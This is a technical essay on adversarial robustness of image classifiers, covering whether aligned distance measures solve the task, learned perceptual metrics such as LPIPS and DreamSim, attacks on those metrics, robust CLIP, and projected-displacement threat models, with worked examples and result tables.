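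For two classes there is an exact version. Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary*, consider a program that judges whether two inputs belong to the same class by classifying both and comparing the answers. They prove that

classification error = ½ − ½ · √(1 − 2 · pair error)

up to swapping the names of the classes. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, its judgement of a random pair is wrong when exactly one of the two inputs is mislabelled, because two mistakes cancel out. That gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and putting 18% into the formula gives back 10%. Bao and colleagues also show that pairs alone are enough to name the classes correctly, provided one class is more common and we know which. Their theorem doesn't cover three or more classes.

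So the lemma also holds approximately, in that a good measure gives a good classifier and vice versa. But all these figures are averages over random inputs, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A measure with an η of 1% could still have a wrong ordering close to every image in the test set.

For the worst case, the reasoning behind Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If an image is 0.3 from the stored example of its own class and 0.7 from the nearest stored example of another class, an attacker can't change the answer by moving the image less than 0.2, half the difference between the two distances.

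That guarantee is in the measure's own units, so it is useful only if small changes to the pixels cause small movements in the measure. A measure can agree with people on ordinary pairs of images and still be easy to attack. *LipSim* (2023) showed this for DreamSim, a perceptual distance tuned to people's judgements of similarity. An attack limited to an L_2 change of 1.0 raised the average DreamSim distance between the original and altered images from 0 to 0.6, three times the safe movement in the example, although people would consider the images identical.

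### Changes within the attacker's reach

Alignment is a condition on all inputs, but robustness depends only on those the attacker can produce. Suppose an attacker can only darken a picture of a house number, by multiplying every pixel by the same factor c between 0.5 and 1. Define the distance between two pictures as |log₂ c| if either is the other darkened by a factor c, and as infinite otherwise. With a budget of 1, each picture's neighbourhood contains its darkened copies down to half brightness.

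This neighbourhood is sound as long as people can still read the number at half brightness, and it is complete against this attacker. But the distance is useless for reading digits, because two 3s in different handwriting are infinitely far apart, just as a 3 and a 5 are. Defining the distance only required knowing that moderate darkening doesn't change the number, not how to tell a 3 from a 5.

The right neighbourhood can be trivial to compute even when robust classification is infeasible. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) outlines an artificial example from earlier work in cryptography. Each input is a coded message followed by a bit that gives the input's class. The code tolerates a few flipped bits, so the message still determines the class after an attack that flips only a few. Counting changed bits therefore gives a sound neighbourhood. A classifier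 can label unaltered inputs perfectly by reading the last bit, but an attacker can flip that bit. A robust classifier would have to work out the class from the message, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient program can learn to do so.

Their main result shows that robustness may depend on knowing the measure even if the measure contains no information about labels. In a simplified version, each input consists of its class encrypted three times, with a different key each time. The attacker can replace only one of the three encryptions, and the measure determines which. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. A developer who knows the measure before training can store a key for an encryption that the attacker can't replace, which makes the model robust. If the attacker can choose the measure after training, it can replace the one encryption that the model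 can decrypt.

A model large enough to hold all three keys could take a majority vote without knowing the metric. The theorem is therefore about models of limited size on a specially constructed task, and it doesn't show that the same is true of photographs. But it does show that knowing the attacker's limits is different from knowing the labels.

The lemma matters more when the attacker can make a wider range of changes. If an attacker can redraw a digit in any way, a sound and complete neighbourhood of a 3 has to contain every possible 3 and nothing else. A program that checks whether an image is in that neighbourhood therefore detects 3s, and ten such checks, one for a stored example of each digit, can classify any digit. With a more limited attacker, the same checks can only identify inputs that the attacker could make from the stored examples. In the darkening example, those inputs are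 darker copies of pictures whose labels we already have.

### Making a label-preserving change and recognising one

An aligned distance is powerful because it can compare any two inputs. Adversarial training needs much less, only a program that takes one labelled input and produces others with the same correct label. A program can do this by rotating a handwritten 3 by a few degrees, even if it can't identify a 3 in different handwriting.

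Tramèr and colleagues' automated attack on MNIST relied on label-preserving changes. They assumed, for example, that a 5 would still be a 5 after a rotation of up to 20 degrees or a shift of up to 6 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide. They checked this assumption in their human study and left out examples that violated it. So producing label-preserving changes also takes some knowledge of the task, but one assumption about rotation applies to thousands of images.

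Number theory has a task for which changes that preserve the label are easy to produce but seem infeasible to recognise. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and let the task be to decide whether a number x is a square modulo N, meaning that some square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by N. Multiplying x by the square of any number that shares no factor with N never changes the answer. With N = 21, for instance, no square leaves a remainder of 5, and none leaves a remainder of 5 × 4 = 20. Anyone can therefore produce endless inputs with the same label as x. But for large N, nobody knows an efficient way to decide the label of every x without the secret primes, and the security of some encryption schemes depends on this difficulty.

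Images are not encrypted numbers, so the example only shows that being able to produce label-preserving changes doesn't imply being able to recognise them. For robustness, producing them is enough to train a classifier on altered inputs and to expose its sensitivity errors. If a classifier correctly classifies a 3 and then misclassifies it after a slight rotation, the mistake is clear without an aligned distance. The altered inputs form a sound but incomplete neighbourhood, meaning that they all keep the original label but don't include every input that does.

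These changes can't expose invariance errors, because they never alter the correct label. Finding such errors requires changes that do alter the label, and those can be easy to produce as well. For example, someone who pastes a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph knows that the main object is no longer a goldfinch.

### The classifier's distance and the oracle's

The worry behind the lemma predates it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2017) also describe robustness in terms of an oracle's distance, and they consider the objection that anyone who could model the oracle would not need a learned classifier.

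In Wang and colleagues' framework, the classifier and the oracle each extract features from the input and then make a simple decision based on those features. A person reading a digit, for example, ignores most of the background. Let d₁(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs in the classifier's features, and d₂(x, x′) the distance in the oracle's. Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if, for two inputs that have the same correct label and are less than δ₂ apart under d₂, it gives the same answer with probability above 1 − η, where η is small.

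Their central theorem assumes that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, which here means that two inputs less than δ₁ apart under d₁ get the same answer except with probability zero. Under that condition, the theorem states that the classifier is strong-robust if and only if, for all x and x′,

d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁

Under this formula, inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the classifier. The paper calls the classifier's topology "finer", but in standard usage this condition makes it coarser, so it is safer to rely on the formula.

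The "if" half follows from continuity, because two inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier and so get the same answer. The proof of the "only if" half assumes that inputs far apart under d₁ get different answers, which continuity doesn't imply. Suppose a classifier extracts the brightness of one background pixel, multiplies it by a million, and labels every image "1". Changing that pixel moves the image a long way under d₁ and not at all under d₂, so the condition fails. But the answer never changes, so the classifier is strong-robust. Wang and colleagues themselves mention a classifier with a constant answer as a trivial case of strong-robustness.

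This gap affects the paper's best-known corollary, that one unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The corollary is false if the decision stage ignores that feature. It is true for a linear classifier that gives the feature a nonzero weight and lets it vary without limit, because an attacker can then change the feature enough to alter the classifier's answer without affecting the oracle's.

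Another corollary states that if the classifier and the oracle use the same features, it doesn't matter which norms they use to measure distance. This is true for arbitrarily small neighbourhoods, because a small enough ball in one norm always fits inside a given ball in the other, but not for a fixed budget. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 colour values, a change of 8/255 in L_infinity distance can be a change of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, in L_2 distance.

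The theorem's condition is much weaker than alignment. It requires that pairs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier, but not that classes are in the right order. A classifier can therefore meet it and still be inaccurate, for example by ignoring features that the oracle needs. Matching the oracle on which pairs are close protects against sensitivity errors but does not solve the task.

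This leaves the problem of where to get the oracle's distance. Wang and colleagues cite neuroscientists who describe human vision as a series of stages that gradually turn an image into a form that makes the decision simple. That supports the two-stage picture but doesn't provide a formula for d₂. Their other example answers the objection better. Researchers who attacked a detector of malicious PDF files checked whether each altered file was still malicious by opening it in a sandbox, a sealed virtual machine that records what the file does. The sandbox worked well as an oracle, but running it is slow and takes a lot of computing resources, so a learned detector is still worth having.

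The lemma is consistent with this example because its reductions preserve the amount of computation. If the distance has to run the sandbox, the classifier built from it does too. A developer may be able to run the sandbox when training and testing a detector, but not on every file that users open. Then someone has practically solved the task, and the solution is still useful for building a faster classifier and checking its robustness.

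Work on fairness faces a similar difficulty. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) proposes that an automated decision system should treat similar people similarly, as judged by a metric specific to the task. Critics object that choosing the metric is the hardest part, since deciding which loan applicants are alike for lending largely determines who should get a loan. The condition also has the same trivial solution as strong-robustness, because a system that treats everyone identically satisfies it.

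### What a better measure can do

The case against looking for a measure has three premises, and they are not equally strong.

- An aligned measure solves the task. This is true, given one labelled example of each class, and the extra computation is modest.
- Nobody can solve the task perfectly. This is true of recognising photographs so far, but it is a fact about particular tasks. The PDF sandbox comes close for one of them.
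- Robustness requires an aligned measure. This is true if the attacker can turn any member of a class into any other. It is false for attackers with a more limited reach, such as one who can only darken a picture.

A perfect measure amounts to solving the task if "perfect" means that it never puts two inputs in the wrong order, for any original. It doesn't if "perfect" means that the neighbourhood contains exactly the label-preserving changes that a limited attacker can make. It also doesn't if "perfect" means matching how different two images look to people, because the fade from a 3 to a 5 showed that such a measure isn't aligned.

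A measure can also improve on L_p without being perfect in any of these senses. In the earlier L_0 example, a handwritten 3 was 20 pixels away from a 5 but 60 away from a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. One such measure compares the original with the altered image in nine positions, unshifted and shifted by one pixel in each of the eight directions, and takes the smallest number of differing pixels as the distance.

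If the digit has a blank margin, the shifted 3 is now at a distance of 0. The 5 is still at least 20 away, because shifting a 5 by one pixel gives another 5, and every 5 differs from the original 3 in at least 20 pixels. The same holds for every other digit. A budget of 19 therefore includes the shifted 3 and excludes all other digits, though computing the distance now takes nine comparisons instead of one. The new distance still isn't enough to identify digits, since a 3 in different handwriting may differ from the original by 100 pixels in all nine positions and so be farther away than the 5. It removes one conflict by using the known fact that small shifts don't change which digit a picture shows.

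## Distances learned from human similarity judgements

Counting pixels in nine shifted positions added one known fact about digits to L_0 distance. People also tolerate blur, small rotations, changes in lighting and much else, and nobody has a complete list of such facts to add by hand. Learned perceptual distances try to get them from neural networks and from people's answers about which images look alike. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed the best-known one, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It compares an image x with an altered version x₀ in four steps:

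1. A network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet, processes both images. Each layer l produces a grid of H_l by W_l positions with a list of numbers at each position. Each number in the list belongs to a channel, which responds to a particular visual pattern.
2. The program divides each list by its Euclidean length, so that every list has length 1.
3. It subtracts the lists at matching positions and multiplies each channel's difference by a weight.
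4. It squares these results, adds them over the channels, averages over the positions and adds up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l · W_l)) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l(h,w) − ŷ₀_l(h,w))‖²

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the lists after step 2, w_l holds the weights for layer l, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

For a single layer with one position and two channels, step 2 turns responses of (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Lowering the second weight to 0.5 reduces it to 0.05. Doubling every response at a position does not change the distance, because (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8).

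To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical faults of image-generating networks. A small extra network then predicted each choice from the two distances, and training adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. For a classifier called VGG, they learned 1,472 weights and kept the rest of the network fixed.

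LPIPS agrees with human judgements mostly because of features that its network learned while classifying photographs. Before any training on the judgements, distances from three classifiers agreed with people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for L_2 distance and structural similarity. Weights learned from the judgements added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on images produced by real programs for tasks such as sharpening and colouring. Retraining the whole network on the judgements improved agreement on the kinds of distortion it had seen, but lowered it on the images from real programs.

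People agreed with each other's choices 73.9% of the time, but a program can score higher. If 80% of people choose the same version, two people picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while a program that picks the majority choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

### What DreamSim changed

LPIPS compares matching positions in small patches, so it captures colour and texture better than pose or layout. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgements about whole images. They used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from a prompt naming one category. The images in a set differed in features such as pose, viewpoint, colour and the number of objects. People chose which of two images was more similar to the third, and the researchers dropped a set as soon as the votes disagreed. The final dataset,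 NIGHTS, has 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

DreamSim joins the embeddings of three large networks into one list and uses 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists as the distance. Two of the networks are versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and the third, DINO, learned from images without labels. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the networks slightly, training about 0.67% as many parameters as the networks contain. For each set, the loss is

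max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected image − distance to the chosen image))

If the image that people chose is at distance 0.30 and the other is at 0.33, the loss is 0.02. The loss reaches zero once the chosen image is nearer by at least 0.05.

This adjustment raised agreement with people from 90.8% to 96.2%. The figure isn't comparable with the 67% to 69% for the earlier distances, because NIGHTS contains only comparisons on which everyone agreed.

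### Adversarial training inside a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the L_p ball with the neural perceptual threat model, which allows every altered image within LPIPS distance ε of the original. It is meant to approximate the set of all changes that people can't notice. Their version of LPIPS takes the square root of the sum and leaves out the learned weights, so it contains no human judgements, and they used people only to test it.

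Perceptual adversarial training follows the usual recipe, but the search inside the neighbourhood is harder because projection onto an LPIPS ball has no simple formula. One of their attacks avoids the problem with a penalty. It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

(how far the classifier prefers a wrong label) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows as the image moves farther outside it. The full attack tries several values of λ and ends by moving the image back into the ball. Training uses a faster version that skips both steps, so some training images lie outside the ball.

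The distance can be computed with a separate network or with the classifier being trained. If it uses the classifier being trained, the neighbourhood changes as the classifier learns. If the classifier stops responding to a stroke that turns a 3 into a 5, the distance between the two digits shrinks, and the 5 may fall within the 3's neighbourhood and be labelled "3". Training on that example could reinforce an invariance error, although Laidlaw and colleagues' results don't show whether it did.

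In a test of whether LPIPS matches what people notice, participants saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a short blank in between, and said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet.

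This is strong evidence that LPIPS ranks these attacks by visibility, but the correlation is between per-attack averages, so individual images at the same LPIPS distance could still differ a lot in visibility. The attacks also searched for classifier errors, and none searched for the most visible change at a given distance. In Kamao and colleagues' 2025 experiment, two learned distances took different values for kinds of change that people found equally hard to notice.

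The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, the recolouring attack shifts an image's colours, and the JPEG attack alters the image in the form JPEG compression uses. "All five" is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under all of the five attacks before it in the table.

| Attack | No adversarial training | L_infinity training | L_2 training | Perceptual training |
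|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L_infinity | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L_2 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| LPIPS penalty attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it more than doubled the best accuracy against all of them together. Its whole gain over L_2 training came from the spatial and recolouring attacks, for which L_p distance is a particularly poor measure. L_2 training did slightly better on the other three. The last row shows that the perceptually trained classifier had almost no robust accuracy even in the kind of neighbourhood it had trained on.

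On CIFAR-10, training directly on all the attacks gave 21.4% accuracy against them combined. Perceptual training gave 21.9% when the distance came from the classifier itself and 27.8% when it came from a separate AlexNet. The AlexNet version was less accurate on unaltered images, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for direct training.

These results are for 2020 classifiers, and the size of the advantage over L_p training may be different now. The L_infinity-trained classifier in the CIFAR-10 comparison had 49.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. Perceptual attacks have also changed, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that attacks based on a hardened version of LPIPS were stronger than earlier ones, though changing the distance also changes which perturbations are allowed.

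### Fooling the distance

An adversary can attack a neural network that measures distance just as it can attack one that classifies. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked LPIPS in both directions, producing pairs of images that look alike but have a large LPIPS distance, and pairs that look different but have a small one.

Their first attack was a search for images that are very different but have a small LPIPS distance. For each of 30 photographs, they set the budget to the LPIPS distance between the photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the photograph as close as possible to a completely different one without exceeding the budget. With VGG features, the result was on average 16 times as far from the original in L_2 distance as the noisy copy. The printed examples look nothing like their originals. An LPIPS ball can therefore be unsound even when its budget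 is only large enough for faint noise.

The second attack maximized the LPIPS distance while keeping the L_2 change small. With VGG features, the distance reached about three times the average between different photographs in the dataset, although the changes were hard to see. The LPIPS ball therefore also leaves out changes that people barely notice.

Both attacks work because LPIPS is far more sensitive to pixel changes in some directions than in others. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that, for small changes of equal L_2 length, LPIPS grows about 112 million times as much in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one.

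Flaws in LPIPS matter even if no outside attacker can exploit them, because perceptual adversarial training itself searches the LPIPS ball for images that raise the loss. If the ball contains a picture of something else, the search may find it, and the classifier then trains on it with the wrong label. The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues offers some reassurance, because it included images from such searches and LPIPS still tracked visibility well. But these searches look for classifier errors, so they don't necessarily find the images where LPIPS is least accurate.

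Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, found the same weakness in every distance they tested, traditional or learned. They took 12,227 comparisons on which people had agreed unanimously and altered the image nearer to the reference, with changes people could hardly see, until a distance ranked it as the farther one. Images altered using only LPIPS also reversed the rankings of other distances, so keeping a distance secret gives only limited protection.

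By 2026, some researchers had stopped relying on a single learned distance. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image-quality scores for its attacks, on the grounds that individual scores can conflict on adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against them. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) lowers the LPIPS distance of its attacks but acknowledges that this doesn't directly show people notice them less. LPIPS can also be misleading for ordinary compression. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), JPEG compression produced lower LPIPS distances than the paper's attack despite leaving significant visible faults.

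### Does a robust distance need a robust model first?

These attacks raise the objection that the approach is circular. Training a robust classifier requires a good neighbourhood, which is supposed to come from a learned distance. But a trustworthy learned distance needs a robust network, and training that network also requires a neighbourhood.

E-LPIPS, Kettunen and colleagues' own repair, mostly avoids adversarial training. It applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and rescaling to both images and averages the LPIPS distance over many such random changes. Together with some changes to the network, this reduced the distance the first attack could achieve from 16 times the noisy copy's distance to 3 times, even though the attacker knew about the defence. Similar averaging had failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a distance is harder to fool because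 the attacker has to control all the internal activations, not only the final answer as with a classifier.

E-LPIPS matched human judgements 69.16% of the time, compared with 68.65% and 70.07% for two ordinary LPIPS versions. Agreement on ordinary images was almost the same even though the distances' resistance to attack differed fivefold. A high score on human judgements is therefore no evidence that a distance will resist deliberate attacks.

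*R-LPIPS* learns the channel weights by adversarial training but leaves AlexNet itself unchanged, and it offers no proof of robustness. *LipSim* does. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the embeddings of two images are never farther apart than the images themselves are in L_2 distance. The earlier guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers was in the distance's own units. The Lipschitz property converts it into pixel units, but the resulting guarantee is again for an L_2 ball.

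Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared these repairs with a simpler idea. They made CLIP itself robust and used the distance between its embeddings. For each training image x, the main version of their method searches an L_infinity ball of 4/255 for the perturbation δ that maximises

‖original embedding of x − new embedding of x + δ‖²

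and then adjusts the new network to reduce this difference. It needs neither labels nor human judgements.

The table shows how often each distance matched people's choices on NIGHTS, first on unaltered images and then when an attacker altered the reference image. The distance in the last row was also trained on people's choices, as in DreamSim.

| Distance | Unaltered | L_infinity attack, 4/255 | L_2 attack, 3 |
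|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it did so when Croce and colleagues used these CLIP models as classifiers. But it also brought the distance closer to human judgement. They suggest that it suppresses features too fragile to carry much meaning and so gives more weight to features such as shape.

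Robust CLIP also seems less prone to the unsoundness in Kettunen's first attack. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, this produced meaningless noise, so two images that look nothing alike had similar embeddings. The image produced with robust CLIP resembled the photograph. Croce and colleagues showed this visually on selected images and did not measure a success rate.

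This method still uses L_p distance, but the L_infinity ball only has to exclude images that the learned distance should place far from the original. People can check that for a small ball, and the ball doesn't have to match human judgement beyond that. The learned distance then ranks images far outside the ball, such as two dogs in different poses. A developer can therefore start without a good perceptual distance, which avoids the circularity.

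The evidence for robustness doesn't extend far beyond the starting ball. The L_2 attack tests a different kind of change, but its budget of 3 is modest, since changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 already gives an L_2 distance of about 6.1. NIGHTS is also an easy test, because everyone agreed on the answers. On the small distorted patches of Zhang's dataset, the tuned robust CLIP's agreement with people fell from 74.9% to 30.2% under the L_infinity attack and to 20.1% under the L_2 attack. The circle is therefore broken for small changes to clear comparisons. For larger changes, the evidence for these distances still comes mainly from ordinary image pairs, the kind of test that failed to reveal how fragile LPIPS and DreamSim were.

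Croce and colleagues also used the distances as classifiers. To detect pornographic images, a program found the most similar of 1,500 labelled images and copied its label. When an attacker changed pornographic images by up to 8/255 to get them labelled safe, DreamSim's accuracy on them fell from 95.6% to 5.4%, and Robust CLIP's fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. This result roughly agrees with Tramèr's lemma, since the network that gave the best robust distance here also gave a fairly robust classifier. A developer may still want the distance, for instance to train a smaller classifier or to test someone else's.

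### Looking alike and having the same label

Even a distance that no attack could manipulate might be wrong for the task, because people were asked which image is more similar, not which has the same label. In NIGHTS, all three images in a set come from a prompt for the same category. Someone might compare a dog facing left with another facing right, but never has to decide whether a dog is more similar to a dog of another breed or to a cat. These judgements therefore don't test whether a distance is aligned with the task of naming the category.

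Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the picture's meaning from influencing people's answers. This choice makes sense for measuring blur or noise, but it removes much of what determines a label. They also acknowledge that fitting a distance directly to people's judgements may not be feasible because those judgements depend on context.

A distance trained on appearance can give little weight to a detail that decides the label. Fu and colleagues found that mirroring the reference image affected DreamSim's choices less than removing the image's colour or structure. Low sensitivity to mirroring suits a program that recognises vans, but not one that has to tell a "b" from a "d" or a left breast from a right one. Training on NIGHTS also made the distance agree with people more on low-level distortions but less on THINGS, a dataset of judgements about object categories. Fu and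 colleagues take this as a sign that people's quick judgements follow appearance more than category.

Two images can also look different when the task treats them as the same. A program that looks for copies of training images should recognise a rotated copy, but in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), rotation increased the LPIPS distance. For textures, two different crops of the same material should be close even though their pixels differ. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared three learned distances on this task, and DreamSim most consistently placed two original crops closer together than an original crop and a generated one. A distance trained on general appearance can therefore transfer to a particular task, but testing is needed to find out which distance does.

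Defenders of these distances can reply that appearance and labels are closely related in practice. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between how well a network's features matched human similarity judgements and how well they worked for classification. Fu and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classification on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, worked better with DreamSim than with any other distance they tried. LPIPS also depends on labels indirectly, because its underlying network learned to classify the objects in ImageNet. But that training would not specifically make LPIPS sensitive to specks in a mammogram.

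In Croce's detection experiment, training on human similarity judgements helped or harmed accuracy on a labelled task, depending on the network. Tuning the main robust CLIP model on NIGHTS lowered its accuracy on unaltered safe images from 88.6% to 78.4%, and on unsafe ones from 92.2% to 85.0%. A robust version of DINO also got worse on both. But another robust CLIP model, adversarially trained with ImageNet labels, improved from 74.2% to 80.2% on safe images and from 79.0% to 80.0% on unsafe ones.

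Laidlaw and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they only want to cover changes that people can't notice. Such changes rarely alter a clear image's label, so it matters little that the people judging similarity weren't asked about labels. But their threat model therefore leaves out visible changes that keep the label, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

Raising the budget to include the sticker brings back the objection, because the larger ball may also include a different sign. Researchers could ask people a question based on the task, such as whether two signs give a driver the same instruction. But the answers would be judgements about labels, and a distance trained on them would be specific to reading road signs.

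## Neighbourhoods fitted to the class labels

A developer who accepts a task-specific measure can use the many label judgements already in the training set. Several designs build the neighbourhood from those labels, without asking anyone which images look alike. One of them, Muthukumar and colleagues' projected displacement, measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards other classes, relative to how far the image could move before its label changed.

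### Movement towards other classes

The exact version of projected displacement takes three steps:

1. Starting from the original image x, find every unsafe direction, meaning one in which a long enough straight move reaches an image with a different correct label.
2. For each unsafe direction u, find g(x, u), the distance the image can move in that direction before it leaves its class.
3. Work out how far the perturbation δ moves the image along u, and divide by g(x, u). The largest result over all unsafe directions is the threat of δ.

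As a formula,

threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

⟨δ, u⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of δ and u. Since u has length 1, this is the length of the part of δ that points along u. Movement in the opposite direction counts as 0.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, a horizontal line separates two classes, and x is at height 1 above it. In a unit direction u at an angle θ from straight down, the distance from x to the line is 1/cos θ, so the threat of a perturbation δ is the largest value of cos θ · ⟨δ, u⟩ over all downward directions u.

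- Moving down by t gives t · cos²θ, which is largest at θ = 0. The threat is t, and it reaches 1 at the boundary.
- Moving up has a threat of 0, however far the input goes.
- Moving sideways by a gives a · sin θ · cos θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. The threat is a/2.

With a limit of 1, the neighbourhood contains nothing below the boundary, so it is sound. It also extends well beyond the largest sound L_2 ball, which has a radius of 1. But it is incomplete, because it excludes sideways moves of more than 2, which have a threat above 1 even though they run parallel to the boundary and never change the label. It also excludes a move of 3 sideways and 1 up, away from the boundary, which has a threat of about 1.08.

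Muthukumar and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the oracle gives the same label throughout the neighbourhood with limit 1, assuming that no input lies exactly on a boundary. They also prove that a classifier that makes no errors must give the original's correct label throughout every such neighbourhood, so robustness in this sense never conflicts with correctness. However, both results follow from soundness alone and would hold even if each neighbourhood contained only the original image, so the theorem doesn't show that the neighbourhoods are large enough to be useful.

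The exact measure also gives the wrong result for the shifted stripes, as L_p distance did. The straight line from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1, 0) passes through (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is plain grey. The image stops being striped by the halfway point at the latest, so the full shift has a threat of at least 2. Changing the limit doesn't help, because these neighbourhoods are convex, meaning they contain the whole straight line between any two members, so any neighbourhood that contains both striped images also contains the grey one.

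A bigger practical problem is that computing g(x, u) means finding where the class of x ends in every direction, which requires the true labelling function.

### Estimating the boundary from training images

The practical version replaces the unsafe directions with the directions from x to actual training images of other classes. To save computation, Muthukumar and colleagues use only k = 50 images per class. They pick the first at random, then repeatedly add the image least similar to those already chosen. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each original has 49,950 directions.

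The distance to the boundary is still unknown, so they replace it with β times the distance to the other image, where β = 1/2. With β = 1, a perturbation could go almost all the way to an image of another class and stay within the limit, even though it would already have changed the label. Setting β to 1/2 amounts to guessing that the boundary is halfway. Writing x̃ for a sampled image of another class, the formula becomes

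threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of [ 2 · max(⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩, 0) / ‖x̃ − x‖² ]

Limiting the threat to 1 is algebraically equivalent to requiring that the altered image be at least as close to x, in L_2 distance, as to every sampled image of another class. Projected displacement therefore still depends on L_2 distance, but it compares the distance to x with the distances to images of other classes instead of setting a fixed limit on the distance to x.

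This makes the measure adapt to the task. Suppose the training set consists of the red 3, green 3 and red 5 from the earlier example, plus a green 5, all in pure red or pure green ink. The table shows the threat of two changes to the red 3.

| Task | Recolour it green | Redraw it as a red 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the colour | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Reading the digit | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Both rows use the same images, so relabelling alone reverses the order of the two changes. A limit of 1 gives the right answer for both changes when the task is naming colours, but when the task is reading digits it wrongly excludes the green 3, because the green 3 is nearer to the green 5 than to the red 3. The practical measure still shares this weakness with L_2.

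The practical threat can also be unsound. In the earlier one-pixel task, the oracle labels a pixel "bright" if its value is at least 0.3, and the dataset contains only the values 0.1 and 0.9. Changing 0.1 to 0.4 has an exact threat of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which correctly exceeds 1. The practical threat is 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.8² = 0.75, which is below 1, so the neighbourhood of a dark pixel includes a bright one.

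The measure can also miss unreadable images. Strong random noise can ruin a picture without moving it far towards any particular training image, so the noise's threat can stay low. Muthukumar and colleagues say they did not design the measure to detect inputs unlike the training data.

Projected displacement is easier to use in attacks than a learned perceptual distance. Each sampled image rules out every perturbation on the far side of a flat boundary, and a program can find the nearest permitted perturbation by correcting for one boundary at a time. Scaling the perturbation down is quicker. If its threat is 1.6 and the limit is 1, multiplying every entry by 0.625 brings it within the limit. The measure needs no training, but it requires storing the sampled images, which for ImageNet come to about 7.5 billion numbers.

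Two variants add information about the task. The first uses a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that show the main object, and counts movement only in those pixels. An automatic program draws the masks. In one example, masking lowered the threat of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The printed formula doesn't explain the increase, because masking makes no difference to a change confined to the object. The code that computed the threats may also have used the mask when measuring the distance to the other image.

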